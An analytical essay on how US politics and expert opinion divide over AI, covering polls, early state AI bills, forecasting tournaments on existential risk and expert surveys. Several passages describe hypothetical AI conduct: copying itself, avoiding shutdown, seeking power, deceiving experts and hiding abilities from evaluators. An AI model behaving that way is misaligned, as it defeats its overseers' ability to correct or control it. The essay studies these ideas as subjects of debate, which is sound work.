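Answers to Annenberg's question on regulation changed little in four months. The overall figure rose from 65% to 68% and the gap between the parties fell slightly, but both changes were within the margin of error. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds. Their spring and summer answers on AI's expected impact had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect consistency and random answers would give a figure near zero. Most people therefore had some real opinion about AI's effects. A third were unsure about the more technical question of whether the federal government or the states should lead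 on regulation.

### Company reputations by party

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinions of some AI companies. Harris, a polling firm, rates the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year for the news outlet Axios. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). These are points on a reputation score, so they are not directly comparable with percentage-point gaps in other polls. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) describes the same shift towards Republicans.

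Anthropic had a partisan gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Harris first included Anthropic in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), so these ratings don't show whether its gap has changed over time.

The Anthropic rating is still hard to explain if voters simply take cues from their party's leaders. Early in 2026, the company refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Republicans who followed his lead should have rated Anthropic lower. Many of them may not have heard of the dispute. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults used Anthropic's Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, and researchers at Caltech found significant party differences in awareness of AI companies, but no major differences for older firms such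 as Google and Amazon. But the people most likely to know Anthropic also follow the news, and in Zaller's model they should be the first to follow their party's leaders.

Axios also suggests that the split widened because young people lean Democratic and fear for entry-level jobs. This may explain some of the gap in 2026. But young people also leaned Democratic in 2024, so age can explain the change only if their opinion of AI companies fell much faster than everyone else's.

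### Party labels and the sources of messages

Party cues on AI may still be weak, because many voters trust neither party on it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. In an NBC News poll in early 2026, 33% of voters called both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Party loyalty looks much stronger when the reported answers don't include "neither". When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans named their own.

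*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Greens in Germany and the Democrats in the US were more likely than other voters to favour four kinds of limits on AI output, including limits for safety and against bias. It describes this as a sign that party elites shape opinion. But the survey did not vary what people heard from those elites, so it cannot rule out that people who already cared about bias chose the Greens or the Democrats for that reason.

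An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning messages at random. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) varied both the content of media messages and their source, then measured support for regulation in a representative American sample. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, workplace automation and the social effects of language models. This is close to the right test, but the abstract describes only the design and gives no effect sizes.

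In another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), some people read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigning, attributed to either the Republican or the Democratic Party. The study compared their answers with those of a control group that did not receive this information. Republicans who read about Democratic deception rated the Democratic Party 0.19 points lower than Republicans in the control group did (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.36 lower), and their own party only 0.02 points lower. Democrats who read about Democratic deception rated the Republican Party 0.12 points lower, but the 95% interval included zero.

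These effects are small, and with several tests, one statistically significant result could be due to chance. The experiment also tests whether people punish a party for misusing AI, and voters who learn of such misuse do not learn from it which AI laws the party supports.

YouGov showed people statements about AI adapted from Pope Leo XIV, technology executives and critics, without saying who had made them. Of those who answered, 83% agreed with the pope that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and people who liked and disliked him agreed at similar rates. Nobody saw the statement with his name attached, so YouGov could not measure how much his name would have changed the answers. A test of party cues would need to show voters the same AI bill, randomly assigning them to see it with Trump's endorsement, a leading Democrat's endorsement or no endorsement.

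## How early state AI bills became partisan, 2019 to 2022

Legislative records can show which provisions made a bill lose support in one party, because legislators vote on a particular text and often change it to win votes. Polls are less useful for this because pollsters usually ask about regulation in general. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied US state AI laws from 2019 to 2022, when neither party had a settled position on AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and followed enacted laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through hearings, amendments and votes.

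They looked for four partisan triggers, meaning features of a bill or its handling that can turn a new subject into a party dispute:

- **Problem definition.** Legislators may describe the same software as secretive or as unfair to Black people.
- **Policy tool.** This can be anything from a notice to job applicants to a ban.
- **Witnesses.** Each party trusts different people, so it matters who testifies.
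- **Policy field.** A bill placed in criminal justice or insurance attracts that field's lobbyists and its old quarrels.

Political scientists call an established field of this kind a policy subsystem. AI has uses in nearly all of them, so a bill's sponsor has some choice about which one to place the bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping". It differs from the more familiar venue shopping, in which campaigners look for the most sympathetic institution, such as a court instead of a legislature.

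States enacted 19 AI measures in those years, most of which only set up studies, promoted the technology or built up government expertise. The researchers concentrated on laws that regulated something, because they most expected the parties to disagree about regulation. They examined five such laws, grouped into four cases.

### Idaho: from bias to the black box

Many American courts use pretrial risk assessments, scores that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime before trial. Judges may consult them when setting bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one such tool, used in Florida, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones.

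Early in 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat in the state Senate, introduced a bill to restrict criminal risk-assessment tools. They presented it as a measure against racial bias. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* quotes Chaney as saying that nobody wanted "racial bias baked into our system".

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned any risk assessment algorithm until tests had shown it to be "free of bias". The algorithm would have had to predict successfully at the same rate for people in legally protected classes as for everyone else, with its error rate balanced between the two groups.

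That standard can be impossible to meet. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk. In each of two groups, it flags 80% of those who would miss court or reoffend and 20% of those who would not, so its errors are balanced. But the groups differ in how many people would miss court or reoffend.

| | Would miss court or reoffend | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
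|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000 people) | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Group B (1,000 people) | 250 | 200 | 150 | 57% |

A flag is much less reliable in group B. If the developer adjusted the tool until flags were equally reliable in both groups, the error rates would no longer match. Both measures can match only if the tool never flags anyone wrongly or the two groups have the same underlying rate. The bill did not specify whether "predict successfully" referred to the reliability of a flag or to overall accuracy, which left the requirement open to dispute. Chaney said in MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools* that the House committee got "bogged down" in how to validate the absence of bias and removed the requirement.

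Some opponents had other objections. Jacobson and colleagues report that one representative, Hartgen, denied that the racial bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, said that cash bail was already unfair to poor defendants and that this mattered more than "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms. He feared that the bill would obstruct bail reform, which relied on the algorithms' scores. Chaney (2019), in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, recalled that resistance was strongest once it emerged that nobody could show the tools were free of bias, because the bill would then have eliminated them.

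Supporters then objected that the tools were closed to inspection. Chaney told the committee that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box", meaning a system whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) opens the records used to build and validate a tool to public inspection, and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. It also bars developers from withholding those records from a court case as trade secrets, but it contains no test for bias.

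The House passed its amended bill 66–2, and Hartgen voted for it. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019) lists one Democrat and one Republican as the opponents. The Senate amended the bill again and passed it 33–0, and the House approved the final version 60–0, according to the Idaho Legislature.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators could unite over transparency but not over bias. This fairly describes the committee's debate, but it doesn't show that the parties were divided. A Republican and a Democrat had launched the bill together as a remedy for racial bias, and some of its critics were defence lawyers who wanted fewer people in jail. Neither chamber held a final vote on the version with the bias test, so there is no record of how the parties would have split over it.

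The original bill also had supporters who cared about different parts of it. ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed it, with amendments, because biased tools kept more people of colour in jail. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, gave it +1 for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group, on a question about public access to information about government. Both reviews date from 18 February, before the House removed the bias test. Both groups could support making the tools transparent without accepting each other's reasons.

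### Illinois: from notice to race reporting

Illinois allows a closer comparison because its legislature dealt with AI in hiring twice. A 2019 law required employers who used AI to review video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. It caused so little concern that the House labour committee did not debate it. Three people registered their support at a House hearing, two of them on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce. On the floor, one Republican called it a "good, you know, personal protection bill", and it passed with votes from both parties.

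In 2021 legislators amended the law to cover employers who relied on AI alone to decide which applicants got an in-person interview. The amendment required these employers to report to the state's commerce department the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and people hired. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

Representative Wheeler, a Republican, was among the amendment's advocates, saying that it involved no application, fee or certification and describing it as "dipping our toe in the water". Opponents objected to the burden on small businesses, even though the amendment had no enforcement provisions. The amendment both raised the subject of race and gave employers a new task, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which of these the opponents minded more.

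The amendment also suggests that the earlier agreement was shallow. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, had warned that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans accepted weak rules because they implicitly endorsed the technology, and that some Democrats accepted them as a first step towards stronger ones. They call this a "pseudo-consensus". If they are right, the parties understood the purpose of the 2019 text differently and were likely to disagree as soon as anyone tried to extend it.

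### Colorado: insurers and facial recognition

Colorado passed two AI laws in successive years with very different votes. The 2021 law, which passed along party lines, dealt with discrimination in insurance pricing. It required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, though Jacobson and colleagues say it lacked enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it, and no academics testified. Legislators argued over how much racial bias existed in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it.

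The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a working group to develop a longer-term policy. This was tougher than self-testing, yet it won Republican votes, some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics testified about how well the technology worked and its biases, and all supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 that had little lobbying experience. Among the technology's users, the police chiefs' association favoured a pause, while the head of an information-sharing consortium said facial recognition could improve public safety if used under reasonable rules.

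The academics may have reassured Republicans, but any of several other differences from the insurance bill could have won Republican votes without the academics. The bill restricted public bodies instead of private companies, covered schools as well as the police, and faced no united industry.

| Law | Problem debated | Main requirement | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, risk scores, 2019 | Racial bias, then secrecy | Public access to records | Bail industry for, defence lawyers against | 66–2, then unanimous |
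| Illinois, video interviews, 2019 | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Chamber of Commerce for, little other activity | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, hiring, 2021 | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Legislators objected on behalf of small businesses | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado, insurance, 2021 | Racial discrimination | Self-testing and reporting | Insurers against, civil rights groups for | Party line |
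| Colorado, facial recognition, 2022 | Several, including discrimination | Pause on purchases, interim rules | Academics for, users divided, developers against | Republicans divided |

Five laws are too few to rank four triggers, especially when several triggers usually changed at once. Studying only enacted laws is also a problem. Republicans held 56 of the 70 seats in the Idaho House, according to LegiScan, so a bill that most of them opposed would have failed and been left out of the study. Democrats controlled the Colorado legislature and could pass a law without any Republican votes. Part of the contrast between the two states may therefore reflect which party controlled the legislature.

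### What legislators and local officials wanted

The survey of state legislators, which ran from late 2021 to early 2022, found the same mixture of agreement and division. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no statistically significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans wanted governments to regulate AI formally, while 53% of Republicans preferred governments to monitor AI and offer incentives. Republicans and Democrats who wanted to start now therefore often had different kinds of regulation in mind.

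| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Would support data privacy legislation | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28 | 31 | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | 36 |

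The question about police included the view of civil rights groups and some researchers that the systems increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods. The question about cars mentioned malfunctions and hacking. The widest gap was over weapons, and that question didn't mention race, so race may not explain the contrast between police and cars.

The researchers invited 7,355 legislators and about 2% took part, so those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, which pulls the totals towards Republican answers. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap has to reach about 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The lack of a significant difference on starting now is therefore compatible with a moderate partisan gap, while the 29-point gap on formal regulation is unlikely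 to be due to chance.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports a larger survey of elected officials in counties, towns and cities, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the partisan gap from 32 points to 16.

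The narrowing of the gap was not statistically significant in the study's main analysis, which used the full five-point scale and corrected for multiple comparisons. Each round used a separate sample, so the study can't show how many individual officials changed their minds. Support for particular policies, such as antitrust rules or a tax on robots, did not change significantly. Many Republicans seem to have accepted the general idea of regulation without becoming more supportive of any specific rule.

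### Business interests and the ownership of racial equality

Jacobson and colleagues attribute much of the division to issue ownership, the association of a subject with one party. Democrats and Republicans had fought over racial equality for decades, so legislators had a familiar cue for bills about biased algorithms but not for bills about opaque ones. The Colorado insurance vote fits this account well, and the Illinois amendment moderately well.

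The other cases fit less well. Discrimination was one of the arguments for Colorado's facial recognition bill, and Republicans sponsored or defended measures against bias in Idaho and Illinois. On a five-point scale, Republican local officials were about 0.8 points less favourable than Democratic ones to auditing hiring systems for bias. That gap was close to the one for ordinary business regulation such as stronger antitrust rules (about 0.7 points), and far smaller than the one for redistribution such as a universal basic income (about 1.7 points). The audit question did not mention race, however, and one that did might have produced a wider gap.

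Material interests match the Republican votes more closely. Republicans accepted notice and consent in Illinois when the Chamber of Commerce did, opposed the Colorado insurance bill along with the insurers, and split over facial recognition when its users were split. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans also ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did as sources to listen to on AI. But the two least popular laws were easy to obey. A few reports to a state agency seem too small a burden to explain a party-line vote, unless companies expected lawsuits or stricter rules to follow. Some opponents may have objected more to the implied accusation of racism than to the paperwork, which would make the dispute partly about status.

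Idaho is the clearest example of business interests producing support for regulation. Bail insurers lose customers when judges release people without bail. New Jersey had cut its pretrial jail population by 20% in the first year after it reduced cash bail and began relying on risk scores. Jeff Clayton, who ran the bail insurers' trade association, was central to drafting and amending the Idaho bill, according to Jacobson and colleagues. He told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill, whether or not anyone found a solution to racial bias. Either version would have made the tools harder to use, so his industry could accept losing the bias test.

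Chaney traces the bill to legal research and to principles published by civil rights groups, and he doesn't mention the bail industry. The other side's positions were also harder to predict from economic interests alone. John Arnold, whose foundation had developed a widely used risk tool, supported transparency even though he expected it to drive private companies out of the field. The bail insurers' stake explains why an experienced lobby backed the bill, but it hardly explains why every Democrat in the final votes supported it.

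The bail insurers were established businesses with lobbyists, whereas AI developers in those years were new to state politics and often absent. Jacobson and colleagues say that developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated, though the cases they studied end in 2022. If Republican legislators were following business, their support for AI rules should have weakened once developers organised, which happened before California's frontier AI bill of 2024.

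## Whether technical knowledge reduces disagreement about catastrophe

All six academics who testified on Colorado's facial recognition bill in 2022 supported it, which may have helped win over some Republicans. Legislators who ask AI experts about catastrophic risk get conflicting answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it effectively zero.

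If experts disagree because some lack information or have never properly heard the other side, long, well-organised discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this twice.

### Months of argument, little movement

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants an incentive to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

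*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reported the results of a tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For lesser catastrophes caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Participants exchanged millions of words, but the paper found "minimal convergence" over the tournament, and the largest disagreement was over AI.

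Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them any time soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. Both findings fit this explanation, but the difference between near and distant forecasts could also reflect a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

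Scott Alexander offered a simpler reason in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thought many participants had barely met the arguments about AI and extinction before, and had to take them in while forecasting a dozen other subjects. So the institute ran a second study on AI alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

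It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of the second group.

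Participants argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. At these meetings, each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Much of even that small change was a response to the news. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments or the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited evidence about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

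By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap, although some participants still felt misunderstood. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the result is little evidence about experts with moderate views. Participants in such projects often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars about their own collaborations across science, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

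### Which evidence would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For 33 of these, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then calculated the risk if the answer was no, which they could do because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each answer is.

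A worried participant with the alias Riley, for example, put the risk of catastrophe at 30%. One crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Riley saw a 55% chance of this, and would then put the risk at 35%. If x is the risk without such a finding:

30% = 0.55 × 35% + 0.45 × x, so x ≈ 23.9%

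The table gives the answers of a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic on five cruxes. Who counts as typical differs from row to row.

| Development by 2030 | Worried: chance it happens | Worried: risk of catastrophe if yes / no | Sceptic: chance it happens | Sceptic: risk of catastrophe if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 55% | 35% / 23.9% | 1% | 1.3% / 1.1% |
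| A leading model seeks power and can keep deceiving human experts | 10% | 18% / 21% | 10% | 0.22% / 0.20% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 75% | 10% / 6% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 33% | 21% / 15.8% | 75% | 1.1% / 1.1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 15% / 33.8% | 1% | No change |

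In the second row, both participants gave a 10% chance of deceptive, power-seeking behaviour in the next few years, yet one put the risk of catastrophe about a hundred times higher than the other. The sceptics did not always expect slower technical progress. In the fourth row, the sceptic was more confident about robots.

The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair more than any other question, but only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%. The other 95% can't be attributed to general outlook, because Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, and 70 years of possible evidence remain after 2030. Sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe that there is more than a 10% chance of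 later putting it at 1%.

The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. The worried group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the centuries. The median year in which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

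The groups' general outlooks differed most clearly in what they treated as the normal course of events. Sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. As an invented example, suppose each group has five such things in mind, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. The chance of all five happening is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. Sceptics would therefore put the risk of extinction at about 3%, and worried participants would put it at about 97%. Two careful people can use the same method and reach opposite answers because they assume different default outcomes.

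The groups also trusted different people. For the sceptics, the most informative crux was learning that superforecasters had become more worried. The median sceptic would have ignored a change of mind among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, but such a change was among the most informative cruxes for the worried group. Deferring to trusted people resembles a voter taking a cue from a party, but it can be reasonable, because trusted people who change their minds have probably seen something new. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is likelier than pressure to conform, though their study could not separate the two.

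### The technical points in dispute

Most of the disagreement about catastrophe is over how AI will develop and what it will cause. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to break down the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and concluded that their differences were mainly causal and predictive rather than moral. The study covers the reasons people gave in public, which may not be what first persuaded them.

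*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known case against treating AI as an exceptional danger. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish three stages that move at different paces. Researchers invent a method, such as a language model, firms build products with it, and people and institutions slowly adopt those products. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption can trail invention by decades, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators want proof that a system is safe.

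This argument applies to catastrophe because slow adoption gives people time to notice failures and correct them. A system cannot do much damage until someone gives it power over something important, and institutions normally require a new system to work well in less important tasks first. *AI as Normal Technology* dismisses the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent, and considers how humans and advanced AI might divide work between them. It recommends policies that reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

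People who see a high risk dispute this on several points, starting with how far capability will advance. They think that extending and combining existing methods may be enough to produce dangerous systems, and that once AI can do AI research, each advance will speed up the next. This could happen inside a few companies, whether or not hospitals or courts adopt AI. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration replied that AI would need new breakthroughs, better robots and more data than text can supply, and that a long tail of important tasks would still require people.

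Specialists, the more worried group, predicted AI test scores better than superforecasters did, though this is a narrower question than catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 tournament questions that had been settled. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists.

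But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and bioweapons. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor could also accept the misses on AI without changing their position, because they think benchmark scores measure methods and are a poor guide to economic effects. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products.

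A second dispute is over whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The high-risk case rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. A system can do almost any task better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it might resist people even if it bears them no malice. It might also learn a goal that looks right in training but makes it behave badly in new circumstances. Sceptics answered that such behaviour is possible but has not been shown to be likely. They argued that deception and violence take effort and carry risks, that few of the goals an AI might have require anyone's death, and that systems trained on human writing will probably absorb human values.

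Sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory, but testing may not settle the disagreement because people interpret the same result differently. A few worried forecasters said that a finding of dangerous abilities would make them less worried, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time and governments might act. Others would be more worried, because the abilities would exist. A test that finds no dangerous abilities is also ambiguous if the system can hide them. One sceptic thought that systems short of superintelligence would be bad enough at deception for testers to notice, which is plausible but is itself a prediction about AI.

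The two sides also view slow institutions differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a safeguard when a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system, while someone who expects rapid progress sees danger in a legislature taking that long to pass a law, because competing companies and governments have reasons to press ahead in the meantime. Both could be right if institutions are slow to adopt AI and slow to regulate it. The outcome would then depend on whether the most dangerous uses require wide adoption.

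### How the camps got their names

People with these views formed recognisable groups, whose names now partly stand in for arguments. "AI ethics" came to mean research on harms from systems already in use, such as biased risk scores in courts. "AI safety" came to mean the study of how people might lose control of more advanced systems, much of it connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The two fields overlap, but they competed for attention. When prominent scientists signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, some ethics researchers complained that such talk distracted from present harms.

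"Accelerationist" began partly as a self-description. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", an online movement whose name parodied "effective altruism", wanted AI developed as fast as possible and put the abbreviation "e/acc" beside their names on social media. "Doomer" is mostly a word that opponents use. Field writes that the online debate had begun to turn "tribal", and gives both words as examples of name-calling.

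The views grouped under these names vary considerably. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues that there are many views rather than two camps, and cites an earlier proposal for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The civil rights and conservative groups in Idaho had done this when they both backed open risk scores. Some of the experts Field surveyed also fit neither camp. One named unethical corporations as the most pressing risk, and another feared slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

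Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had written papers for a leading conference. He found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that operators could always turn off a misbehaving system. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution. The survey also gives average answers for safety researchers, other academics and people in industry, so readers can roughly compare how answers vary with the label "safety researcher" and with the type of employer.

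| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
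| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. Safety researchers differed from both, most of all on whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch will work. The groups hardly differed on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. On these figures, whether people work in AI safety predicts their views far better than whether they work for a company or a university.

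That comparison is weaker than it looks. The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers, so a difference of less than about 0.7 between industry and academics could easily be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The label "safety researcher" is also partly circular, because someone who thinks the risks are overstated is unlikely to choose a career in reducing them.

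The type of employer also doesn't measure financial stake. An academic may receive research funding from a company, and an engineer in industry may own no shares in an AI developer. Field did not ask about either, so his survey can't show whether people with a financial stake in AI play down its dangers. The leaders of several AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which suggests that a financial stake doesn't always have this effect, although critics suspect such companies of seeking regulatory capture.

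Field favours ignorance as an explanation for the disagreement. He found that 63% of the experts he surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that people who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also arise because worried people seek out the literature. The survey tested the effect of information directly by randomly assigning participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. None of the passages clearly changed participants' views, though five minutes or less of reading provides little information.

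The experts most worried about AI were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so each camp has some evidence for claiming that the other does not know the subject.

"Normal technology" may be turning into a label as well. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell praised the phrase as a bumper-sticker catchphrase but expected people to misinterpret it. The reviewer also noted that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, a limit that people who know only the slogan could easily miss. The opposing *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but opponents could say the same of any reassuring argument, whether or not it is correct.

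### Scientific knowledge and the public

Dan Kahan and colleagues examined the same question among the public in a 2012 study of climate change. They surveyed 1,540 American adults, tested their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. People with the highest scores were slightly less worried overall and more divided, though they should have been the most worried if lack of knowledge explained indifference. As scores rose, concern increased a little among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, and fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

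Kahan and colleagues explained this by what an individual stands to lose. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but holding the wrong one can lose that person the respect of friends and colleagues. People who are good with evidence are better at finding reasons for the view their group expects. This explanation is close to the status account, but the survey observed people at only one time, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Well-informed people may have heard more from the sources they already trusted, as Zaller's model of party cues would also predict.

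In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a large national survey to check whether the pattern held for other subjects. Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided by politics or religion over stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. They found little sign of this for genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Both are technical subjects with disputed risks, so technical difficulty alone does not make knowledgeable people more divided. The subjects that did divide them were ones on which political or religious groups had already taken sides.

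In 2025, most people's views on AI regulation looked more like views on genetically modified food than views on climate change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that knowledge of AI, but not ideology, predicted support for regulation. It did not report whether knowledge narrowed or widened the gap between American Democrats and Republicans. If the parties settle on opposing positions, the climate research suggests that their best-informed supporters will diverge most, and teaching people how language models work would not be enough to prevent this.

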